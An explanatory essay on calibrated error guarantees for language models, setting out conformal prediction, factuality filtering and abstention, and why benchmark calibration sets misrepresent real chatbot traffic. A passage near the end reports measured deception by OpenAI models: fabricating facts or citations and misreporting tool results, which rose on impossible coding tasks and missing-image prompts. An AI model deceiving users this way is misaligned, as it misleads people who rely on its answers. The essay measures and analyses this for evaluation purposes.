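# Representativeness of language model calibration sets relative to real user traffic

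## What a calibrated guarantee promises and what it assumes about the questions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's scores on a sample of checked cases to set a threshold with a known error rate on new cases. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose fluent answers are sometimes false. The method works on any model, even one that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface, and it limits how often answers will be wrong, for example to no more than one time in ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 papers on this use of the method and finds that about twice as many appeared in 2025 as in 2024.

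The calibration set is the sample of checked cases. It consists of questions, the model's answers, and labels recording which answers are correct. User traffic is the prompts that people send to a deployed system, each with any conversation that came before it. A calibration set is representative if it resembles user traffic closely enough that an error rate promised on the set also holds on the traffic. Most published calibration sets consist of curated benchmark questions, so they may not resemble user traffic. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the guarantee covers and where its proof requires the two to match.

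### From scores to a threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, with an image classifier. The classifier has finished training and stays fixed. Its user sets aside some labelled images that it has never seen, about 500 in their example, and gives each a score that is high when the classifier was badly wrong: one minus the probability it assigned to the true label. The user then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as threshold the one at rank

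⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the target error rate (the share of cases allowed to fail), and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image the method returns every label whose score would fall at or below the threshold. That set of labels contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α.

With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. The threshold is the 451st smallest score, and 49 scores lie above it.

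The guarantee uses rank 451 rather than 450, which is exactly 90 percent of 500, because the new case's score has to be counted with the other 500, making 501. If the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 501 ranks, it falls among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, or 90.02 percent. Rank 450 would give 89.8 percent, just short of the guaranteed 90 percent.

The guarantee depends on the "if" in that argument, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution have this property, and so do random draws without replacement from a finite pool. Here, it means that if the 500 calibration questions and the new one were shuffled together, a reader could not tell from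 the questions which one came from the user.

The proof is short enough to give whole, roughly as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, set it out (leaving ties aside):

1. The new score is at or below the 451st smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 451 smallest of all 501 scores. This is a fact about sorted lists and holds for any numbers whatever.
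2. The same fixed rule produces every score, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. (Nobody may have tuned the rule on the calibration cases.)
3. Exchangeable scores are equally likely to fall in any order, so the new one is among the 451 smallest with probability 451/501.

Without exchangeability, the first step still holds, but the probability in the last step is no longer guaranteed. If users ask harder questions than those in the calibration set, the scores for those questions cluster in the top ranks, and more than a tenth of them can exceed the threshold.

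The proof does not depend on the quality of the model or the score. A worthless score still gives a valid guarantee, but the label sets become too large to be useful. A very small calibration set can also make them too large. At α = 0.1, for example, eight cases give rank ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores to rank. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and the method returns every possible label.

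### Two averages

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average across questions and calibration sets.

Angelopoulos and Bates use two groups of people to show that the guarantee is an average over questions. One group makes up 90 percent of cases and the other 10 percent. A method that is always right for the large group and always wrong for the small one still meets a 90 percent guarantee. For a chatbot, the small group might be people asking about drug doses. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible in general, but each group named in advance can have its own guarantee if it has enough calibration cases.

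The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, which is easier to overlook. Suppose two teams each draw 500 questions at random from the same source and compute their thresholds. The thresholds will differ, and so will their coverage, the share of new cases on which each threshold succeeds. For independent draws, coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down, a result Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(451, 50), which has a mean of 90.02 percent and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in fourteen yields coverage below 88 percent.

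A developer normally has one calibration set and applies its threshold to all the traffic that follows. If that set was an unlucky draw, the resulting threshold affects every user for as long as it stays in service. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows formally that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the realised coverage, while the lower tail of the Beta distribution shows how often a bad calibration sample occurs. A larger calibration set reduces this risk. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88 and 92 percent.

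Some methods offer a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples answers from a language model until the collection probably contains an acceptable one. It calibrates the stopping rule so that the error rate stays under its target with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set. This protects against an unlucky draw of calibration questions, but neither this method nor a larger sample corrects for drawing them from a source that doesn't match user questions. The 1.3-point spread assumes that calibration questions and user questions match perfectly.

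### Factuality filtering

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot writes paragraphs, and nobody can list every paragraph it might have written. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way round this. They count an answer as correct if some body of reference knowledge supports all of it. Deleting claims makes an answer less specific and so easier to support, and an answer with no claims left cannot be wrong. The threshold then decides how much to delete. The procedure, now usually called factuality filtering, runs as follows:

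1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The rule that worked best in their tests draws five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them support the claim.
3. For the calibration questions, people label every claim as true or false. For each question one then finds the lowest threshold at which every claim that survives is true, and stays so at all higher thresholds. That number is the question's score.
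4. One sorts these numbers across the calibration set and takes the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
5. For a new question, one deletes the claims that score below this threshold, and a language model joins the rest back into prose.

In an invented example, a user asks about the Eiffel Tower, and the answer splits into five claims, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

| Claim | Score | Label |
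|---|---|---|
| It stands in Paris | 0.98 | true |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | 0.93 | true |
| It opened in 1889 | 0.85 | true |
| It was 250 metres tall when it opened | 0.62 | false |
| Visitors can go up to three levels | 0.41 | true |

If thresholds move in steps of 0.01, the lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.63. A threshold of 0.62 keeps the false claim about the height, while 0.63 removes it and leaves three claims, all true. The 0.63 threshold also removes the true claim about the visitor levels, which has a lower confidence score than the false claim. For an answer with no false claims, the lowest safe threshold would be zero.

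Suppose that 500 calibration answers have each produced such a number and that the 451st smallest, 0.80, becomes the threshold. If a new user had asked the Eiffel Tower question, the filter would have kept the first three claims, and the shortened answer would have been entirely true. If the threshold had been 0.50, the false height would have stayed in, and the answer would have been among the one in ten that the guarantee allows to fail. The filter doesn't need labels for the new answer. The theorem only has to show that the new question's own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown, is at or below 0.80 with probability at least 90 percent. Mohri and Hashimoto prove this in one line, which begins "by exchangeability" and is the rank argument given above.

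Under this guarantee, an answer counts as a success if it contains no false claims. One error among ten claims is a failure, just as ten would be. An answer whose claims have all been removed is a success. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that allows a fixed share of false claims, but found that it gained little.

The experiments used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 50 inputs from each of three datasets: requests for short biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. The researchers labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. About a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised that to about 80 percent while removing about half of the claims. On the Google questions, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points while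 removing about a quarter of the claims.

To check the guarantee, they split each dataset randomly in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured factuality on the other. Average factuality followed the target closely, but results varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This much variation is expected with 25 calibration questions. At α = 0.2, the Beta formula alone gives a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and measuring factuality on only 25 other questions adds noise.

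A random split makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. The experiment therefore confirms only that the algorithm does what the theorem describes when the exchangeability assumption is true. It cannot show whether a threshold fitted on biographies would hold for the questions people ask a chatbot.

### Abstention, and which errors its bound counts

A simpler policy decides only whether to give the answer, without changing it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) have the model produce several responses to a question, then use the same model to check which ones agree. The candidate answer is the response that matches the most others, and its confidence score is the number of matches. If the score is below a threshold λ, the system abstains, for example by replying "I don't know".

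They set the threshold with conformal risk control, a generalisation of the rank rule. Let L(λ) be the share of calibration questions that the system answers and gets wrong at threshold λ. The chosen threshold is the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) · L(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 questions and α = 0.1, this is the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most 49 wrong answers. The added 1/(n + 1) accounts for the new case, which is treated as wrong in advance. The proof uses exchangeability as before, along with the fact that raising λ only turns answers into abstentions, so the number of wrong answers cannot increase.

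Like the other marginal guarantees, this bound holds on average over calibration sets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability, but these need a larger margin. With n = 500 questions, the basic rule needs a margin of 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 percentage points, while a standard confidence bound at the 90 percent level needs about 4.8 percentage points.

The loss in this method is 1 when the system answers and the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The guarantee therefore bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. The error rate among the answers users see can be much higher. For example, if a system declines 700 of 1,000 questions and answers 300, 100 of them wrongly, its error rate over all questions is 10 percent. That satisfies a 10 percent bound, even though one in three of the answers given is wrong.

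Bai and Jin (2026) call the two quantities marginal and selective deployment risk in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss from answering, taken over all cases, and suits an operator with a fixed limit on total harm. Selective deployment risk is the average loss per answered case, and suits an operator who wants to release only low-risk answers. The selective risk is also the relevant one for a person deciding whether to believe an answer they have just read.

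The error rate among accepted answers is also the harder of the two to control, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If 30 of 300 accepted answers are wrong and a slightly higher threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 10 percent to 10.7. The standard theorem of conformal risk control therefore does not apply directly to this rate, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out. The paper names two methods that target it. COIN uses upper confidence bounds, and LEC rewrites the condition as a constraint on an expected value. Bai and Jin have a third method, whose guarantee holds at any sample size, but its basic version again requires exchangeable data.

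The choice of event matters for representativeness because the error rate among answered questions equals the error rate among all questions divided by the share answered. A developer who quotes a 10 percent bound over all questions has to report the share answered too, and that share is measured on the calibration questions. If users ask questions that lower the model's confidence, it will refuse more of them. Even if the bound over all questions still held for user traffic, the error rate among answered questions could be much higher than it was in calibration. Filtering claims out of answers could cause the same problem, since an answer with every claim removed counts as correct, though Mohri and Hashimoto report that on the biographies most answers lost about half their claims and few lost all of them.

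### Any distribution, provided that it is the same one

Writers often describe conformal prediction as "distribution-free". Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the guarantee needs no conditions on the distribution of the data, such as smoothness or a bell-shaped curve, and none on the model. The questions may be all trivia, all tax law, or a mix of topics and languages. But the calibration cases and the new case must come from the same distribution, so a threshold fitted on trivia carries a guarantee only for trivia.

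The mildest way to break this condition is covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, while the relation between input and outcome stays as it was. For a language model this means that different questions arrive, or the same ones in different proportions, while the chance that a given answer to a given question is correct does not move. Tibshirani and colleagues showed the effect on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They built intervals meant to cover 90 percent of new measurements and repeated the exercise 5,000 times. On test data from the same source, coverage averaged 90.2 percent. They then resampled the test data so that some kinds of wing section and air flow became more common. Coverage fell to 82.2 percent, which is nearly twice as many misses, although the physics had not changed. (Reweighting the calibration cases by how much more common each kind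 had become, the density ratio, repaired the average. In this experiment they knew the ratio exactly.)

Other changes go further than covariate shift. A new model version, a different sampling temperature or a rewritten system prompt alters the model's answers, and so the chance that it answers a given question correctly. The calibration labels then describe the old system, and reweighting the questions cannot correct them.

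Mohri and Hashimoto, who brought these methods to language models, write in their limitations section that the factuality guarantee may be lost if "the distribution of inputs were to change drastically". They add that when a calibration set spans several tasks or users, the factuality for any one of them may differ significantly from the target. But the theorem does not cover even a small mismatch between the calibration questions and later ones. A slight mismatch will probably do little harm, but that judgement depends on the particular questions and model and needs its own evidence.

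The first assumption Quach and colleagues list is that prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, in calibration and in use. They think this is reasonable for the tasks they study, which are question answering, summarising news articles and drafting reports on chest X-rays. They also state that the assumption "does not include multi-turn dialogue where successive prompts are dependent", and they exclude any shift in distribution between calibration and testing. These two exclusions rule out much of a public chatbot's traffic, because people ask follow-up questions and their topics change with the news and the school term.

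They also assume that the function that labels an answer as acceptable is a good proxy for quality. In their experiments, this function automatically compares the answer with a human reference. They write that the most reliable check would be to have real users judge the answers, and that a calibration set built that way "would be ideal, but also often costly to obtain".

Recent work keeps the condition and states it more prominently. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, offers a single "reliability level" to consult before deploying a system for tasks such as answering math questions or triaging support tickets. The introduction says that the guarantee assumes only that calibration and test items are exchangeable. In the experiments, the calibration items come from benchmarks. GPT-4.1-nano, a small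 OpenAI model, has a reliability level of 89.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 66.5 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model and method are the same, so the 23-point difference comes from the questions. A company that wants a reliability level for its support tickets can't use either number without first labelling answers to a sample of those tickets.

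## How curated question sets differ from what users ask

Calibration needs labels, but support tickets and almost everything else people type into a chatbot come without correct answers. Researchers have therefore mostly used questions that someone had already paired with an answer or a reference text. A few of these question sets appear repeatedly in papers on conformal prediction.

### The published calibration sets

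FActScore is a list of people whose biographies a model has to write. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 601 people from it, each with a Wikipedia page. Every prompt is "Tell me a paragraph biography about" followed by the name. To get far more cases, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, again with a single template. They also used MedLFQA, which pools four older collections of medical questions.

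| Set | Size | Where the questions come from | What the answers are checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 601 people | Names put into one template | The person's Wikipedia page |
| Wikipedia biographies | 8,516 people | Names sampled from Wikipedia, put into one template | Passages from Wikipedia |
| MATH | 12,446 problems | Competition-style mathematics in seven categories and five levels of difficulty | A known correct answer |
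| Natural Questions | 10,000 queries, in the version Chen and colleagues use | Queries that people typed into a search engine | A short and a long answer supplied with each query |
| MedLFQA | 4,851 questions | HealthSearchQA (3,047), K-QA (1,077), MedicationQA (627) and LiveQA (100) | An answer written by a person or a language model |

The last column largely explains the one before it, because a question could enter one of these sets only if somebody had a way to mark the answer. Even then, the basis for marking can be weak. In K-QA, physicians answered only 201 of the 1,077 questions, and a language model answered the rest.

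The experiments often use only a small part of a question set. Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 inputs from each of their three sets. Unless those files are in random order, the resulting thresholds carry no guarantee even for the rest of the same file. Cleaning also changes what a set represents. Cherian and colleagues removed some prompts unrelated to health from HealthSearchQA, which is sensible in a medical benchmark, but a real health chatbot also has to handle such prompts.

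Cherian and colleagues counted how often people had viewed the Wikipedia page of each subject in their set of biographies in January 2023. About 40 percent of the subjects had at least 100,000 views that month, and 1.5 percent had fewer than 100. They found that the usual single-threshold filter leaves errors more often in biographies of people who probably appear rarely in the model's training data. The filter's average error rate therefore depends on the mix of famous and obscure people in the set, and it would be different for users who ask mostly about local councillors or their own relatives.

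### What people bring to a chatbot

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on safety testing released with the model, lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses of ChatGPT. Of these, only health has its own set in the table, and none of the sets includes requests for a cover letter or a working program.

Curated sets and user traffic also differ in the topics of their factual questions. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5.2 models, OpenAI used a classifier to identify ChatGPT prompts in five areas where facts matter: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Natural Questions probably includes some of these topics, since real people wrote its queries. But they wrote them for a search engine, and the benchmark needs a reference answer for each query, which doesn't yet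 exist for a question about this morning's news.

The prompts also differ in form. The FActScore template is six words and a name, while someone who wants comments on an academic essay will often paste in the whole essay and then ask for changes to the third paragraph. All the sets in the table consist of single questions that make sense on their own. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the conversations in one of its production-derived test sets as "highly multiturn" and says they cover several languages. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on voice models, adds that real conversations often include ambiguous context, longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model. A labeller can't determine the correct answer to a message like "and for the other one?" without knowing what came before it.

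A model's error rate on the same questions can vary with the language they are asked in. OpenAI had professional translators translate the test questions of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Mouzouni used for calibration. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 8.7 percent of the questions wrong in Spanish and 19.2 percent wrong in Yoruba. A threshold set on the English exam would therefore be a poor guide to Yoruba traffic even if Yoruba speakers asked the same questions as those on the exam, which they presumably don't.

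Users also ask questions that have no good answer. They ask about an image they forgot to attach, leave out a detail the answer depends on, or assume something happened that didn't. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's thinking model had a recall of 0.53 on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, meaning that it abstained on about half of the questions where it should have. If every question in a calibration set has an answer, these cases have no influence on the threshold.

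When a question is ambiguous, a factuality filter can leave a misleading answer even if every remaining claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment included the name John Estes, from FActScore. GPT-4 replied that this could be a blues guitarist, a Texas politician, an American football player or a screenwriter, and that it needed more information. The filter deleted everything except the guitarist. The shortened answer counts as correct under the filter's guarantee, but a user who meant the football player would have received a confident paragraph about the guitarist.

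### Answers with nothing to check

Many people ask chatbots for things that require no factual claims, such as a bedtime story, a warmer tone for an email or a name for a cat. Responses to these requests count as successes under a factuality bound, as does an answer from which a filter has removed every claim. Opinions can also count as successes. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the subjective claims as correct.

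All the errors therefore fall on the answers that make factual claims, so the error rate among those answers can be far higher than the overall rate. If 30 percent of answers contain a checkable claim, a 10 percent bound on the error rate over all answers allows a third of the answers with claims to contain a false one. The error rate can also be far above the overall rate among the questions that an abstaining system answers.

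Drawing the calibration set from real traffic does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a developer samples 500 questions at random, and 350 of the answers make no factual claim. The lowest safe threshold for each of those 350 is zero. The developer still sets the overall threshold at the 451st smallest of the 500. The 49 answers with higher thresholds are all among the 150 factual answers, so a false claim survives in 33 percent of the factual answers. Calibrating on factual questions alone would have reduced this to about 10 percent of factual answers, or about 3 percent of all answers.

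The first guarantee holds for the traffic as a whole, but a person asking about a drug dose would assume it held for questions like theirs. To protect factual questions, a developer has to treat them as a separate population and be able to recognise them before the answer is sent.

Emptied answers can inflate the usual score, so Chen and colleagues also report the share of benchmark answers that keep at least one claim, and the factuality of those answers alone. This works for benchmark questions because each has a factual answer, so an empty reply means that the filter removed too much. In user traffic, a reply may have contained no claims to begin with. A developer would have to count the claims before and after filtering to tell a poem that never had any from a medical answer that lost them in filtering.

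### The same models on both kinds of question

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported error rates for the same models on real and on curated questions. The real questions were prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. The curated questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. The error rates on ChatGPT prompts, which OpenAI published in a chart, appear here beside the SimpleQA results.

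| Model | ChatGPT prompts: claims that are wrong | ChatGPT prompts: responses with a major error | SimpleQA: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

The gap between 4.5 and 40 percent does not isolate how much harder the curated questions are. The models could browse the web on the ChatGPT prompts but not on SimpleQA, which alone may account for much of the gap. The units also differ. A ChatGPT response from gpt-5-thinking contained about seven correct claims on average, many of them presumably easy, while a SimpleQA answer is a single fact.

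Comparing models within each column avoids part of this difficulty, since the conditions within a column stay the same. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts fell by 65 percent, while the hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell by 13 percent. Someone who had only the SimpleQA results would have missed most of the improvement that ChatGPT users saw. The ranking of the models also differs between the two sets, with gpt-5-main making fewer errors than o3 on ChatGPT prompts but slightly more on SimpleQA.

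On other curated questions, gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 by more than it did on ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI also tested both models on FActScore biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions that a language model wrote to draw out long, detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts. With browsing on, as in the ChatGPT test, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on these questions, compared with 2.8 times fewer on ChatGPT prompts. The graders were not identical, which may explain some of the difference. Still, this is the closest comparison in the system card between users' questions and the kind that conformal papers calibrate on.

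OpenAI repeated the production measurement in December 2025 for a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. With browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1 percent in each of the five factual domains. OpenAI has since moved towards harder questions. In April 2026, it measured GPT-5.5's hallucinations on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and noted that these conversations are not representative of traffic.

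OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of those models, measures factual errors on three sets of prompts. One represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, one contains failures that users flagged, and one contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI states that none of the resulting rates reflects the error rate in production. The first set comes nearest to what a factuality guarantee would need, because it leaves out requests with nothing to check. The results also show that the choice of questions still matters for current models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller new model, made over 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30 percent fewer on the other two sets. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer on all three.

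OpenAI went back to using only flagged conversations to test hallucinations in GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model of September 2026. In the hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it expects error rates on these conversations to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". The results show that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on cases where earlier models went wrong, but not how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

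OpenAI's announcement of Astra included a single hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate was 4.2 percent at first, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. A change of a few points could halve or double a 4 percent rate.

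The newer test's questions seem to be harder than the ChatGPT prompts on which gpt-5-thinking scored 4.5 percent a year earlier, since Sol scored 12.2 percent on the newer test. Astra's 4.2 percent may therefore be a larger improvement than the two similar scores imply. Readers can't confirm this, because the system card gives barely any details of the internal hallucination test, not even the number of items, according to Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini quotes.

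### Questions chosen because a model failed on them

Flagged conversations come from real users, but they are as curated as exam questions because someone selected them for containing a wrong answer. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks in a similar way. It uses these conversations, which are based on challenging production data, to test whether a model breaks its content policies. OpenAI introduced them because recent models scored close to perfectly on its older standard set, which could no longer measure improvement.

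A curated question set can differ greatly from ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI added a benchmark of conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model gave an acceptable response in 27.3 percent of cases, and the October version in 92.6 percent. OpenAI built the test around cases where its existing models were falling short, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The August figure therefore does not mean that ChatGPT was failing almost three-quarters of the people in distress who wrote to it.

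A threshold set on questions easier than those users ask lets too many errors through. One set on harder questions will usually make the system delete or decline more than it needs to, so users lose correct answers but the error rate stays under its limit. A cautious developer might accept that. But the "hard" questions are the ones an earlier model failed, and the new model may fail on different ones.

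Choosing questions that an old model got wrong also distorts comparisons. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 40 errors in common, a test made of the older model's 100 errors gives it an error rate of 100 percent and the newer one 40 percent, although the two are equally good. Rerunning the older model would reduce the effect, since it won't repeat every mistake. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi similarly notes that OpenAI's flagged conversations in theory give any new model a small edge.

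The result for GPT-5.5 was mixed for a different reason. OpenAI found that its individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. The factuality guarantee described earlier applies to whole answers, so a developer who relied on the claim-level figure would expect far more improvement than they would see under the guarantee.

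A fixed factor for converting a rate on hard questions into a rate on ordinary traffic may not hold for newer models. OpenAI uses such a factor in its test for gender stereotypes, where a user gives a name and then makes a request. It chose the test's more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and divides the measured bias by ten before reporting it. But it based the difficulty on the answers of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that showed high rates of bias on these prompts, so the factor may not be ten for a newer model. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to be about ten times less biased in typical use. In the GPT-5.5 card, it still divides by ten but writes only that it expects them to be less biased.

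Its tests for deception make a fixed conversion factor look even less plausible. Deception here includes fabricating facts or citations and misreporting what a tool returned. OpenAI ran the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 thinking models on real traffic and on several curated tests:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
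| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, with a strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

Deception fell by almost four-fifths on traffic but more than doubled on prompts with missing images. OpenAI traced part of the increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which didn't allow the model to reply that there was no image. If such prompts are rare in traffic, even a high failure rate on them barely changes the overall rate. But users of a product that reads numbers from uploaded charts might send them every day.

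Artificial prompts can also be too easy. OpenAI tested its voice models on difficult production conversations and on synthetic ones generated from its safety policies. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, the older voice model gave unsafe responses to 12 percent of the production prompts and 28 percent of the synthetic ones. For its successor, GPT-Live-1, the rate fell to 9 percent on the synthetic prompts but rose to 18 percent on the production prompts, although OpenAI notes that the rise was not statistically significant. The company thinks that good results on clear, constructed risks may not carry over to the subtler situations that users create.

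In adversarial simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were safe, compared with 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the new model on live traffic, and is still investigating the discrepancy.

Even a representative sample of prompts can give different results from production traffic. To test GPT-5.5 for deception, OpenAI generated new responses to a representative sample of ChatGPT prompts. As a check, it did the same with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had already answered such prompts in production. The deception rates in the new responses differed from those in production, though the model and the distribution of prompts were the same. OpenAI concluded that its estimates are probably meaningfully biased. It suspects that removing personal details from the conversations before testing is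 one cause, particularly for fabricated facts.

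## How far the error rate moves when the questions change

If only the mix of questions changes, simple arithmetic gives the new error rate. At a fixed threshold, a system's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of question, weighted by how often each kind comes up. Take an invented chatbot that receives three kinds:

| Kind of question | Error rate at the threshold | Share of calibration set | Share of traffic |
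|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 6% | 70% | 30% |
| Health | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Law | 30% | 10% | 40% |

On the calibration mix, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 9.6 percent, just inside a 10 percent target. On the traffic mix, it is 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 30 = 17.4 percent. The rate is higher because law questions, which have a 30 percent error rate, are four times as common in traffic as in the calibration set. The model and its error rate on law questions are the same in both cases.

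Multiplying each kind's change in share by its error rate gives its contribution to the extra 7.8 percentage points. General knowledge loses 40 points of share, which removes 2.4 points of error. Health adds 1.2 points and law adds 9. A developer who compares a calibration set with traffic should therefore look first for questions that are both error-prone and under-represented in the calibration set. Traffic can also have a lower error rate than the calibration set. If 90 percent of traffic were general knowledge and the rest health, 6.6 percent of answers would fail.

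The overall error rate stays between 6 and 30 percent for any mix of questions, provided that every question belongs to one of the three kinds and each kind has the same error rate in traffic as in the calibration set. The second condition is a strong assumption. For example, the health questions in the calibration set might be mostly about vitamins, and those in traffic mostly about drug doses. The 12 percent error rate for health questions would then be an average over the wrong mix.

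Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer calibration questions in each. In a calibration set of 500, only 50 questions are about law. The 30 percent error rate is therefore based on 15 failures and has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Because law makes up 40 percent of traffic, this alone adds about 2.6 points of uncertainty to the estimate of 17.4 percent.

Real error rates can differ between kinds of question as much as the invented ones do. For example, Mouzouni's reliability levels for GPT-4.1-nano differed by 23 points between grade-school math and exam questions. On a mix with nine math problems for every exam question, the model's most frequent answer would be wrong about 12.5 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent on an equal mix.

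### Bounds from the distance between two mixes

A developer who does not know the error rate for each kind of question can still use a general bound based on the total variation distance between two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

For a list of categories, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. For the invented chatbot, this is (40 + 10 + 30) / 2 = 40 percentage points, or 0.4. The event with the largest gap is "the question is about health or law", which has a probability of 30 percent in the calibration set and 70 percent in traffic.

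A wrong answer is an event too, so its probability can't differ by more than 0.4 either. The error rate on traffic is therefore at most 9.6 + 40 = 49.6 percent. This bound is correct but too loose for a developer to plan around, because it allows almost half the answers to be wrong.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which 40 percent of traffic moves from questions the system never gets wrong to questions it always gets wrong. In the example, the group error rates differ by at most 24 points (30 minus 6), so the shift can add at most 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 points. That gives an upper bound of 19.2 percent, close to the true rate of 17.4 percent. But calculating this tighter bound requires knowing the highest and lowest group error rates, so it loses the advantage of the general bound, which can be calculated without them.

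Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a version that covers far more situations, including cases that depend on one another, as successive messages in a conversation do. Let Z be the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same list after the new case has traded places with calibration case i. For the standard method, the loss of coverage below the target is at most

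(1 / (n + 1)) · Σ d(Z, Zⁱ)

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration cases. If the cases are exchangeable, trading places makes no difference, every term is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

This generality makes the bound even looser. Each trade puts two cases out of place, so for independent cases at a distance of 0.4, each term can be as large as 2 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.64. With 500 calibration cases and a 10 percent target, the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is about 74 percent.

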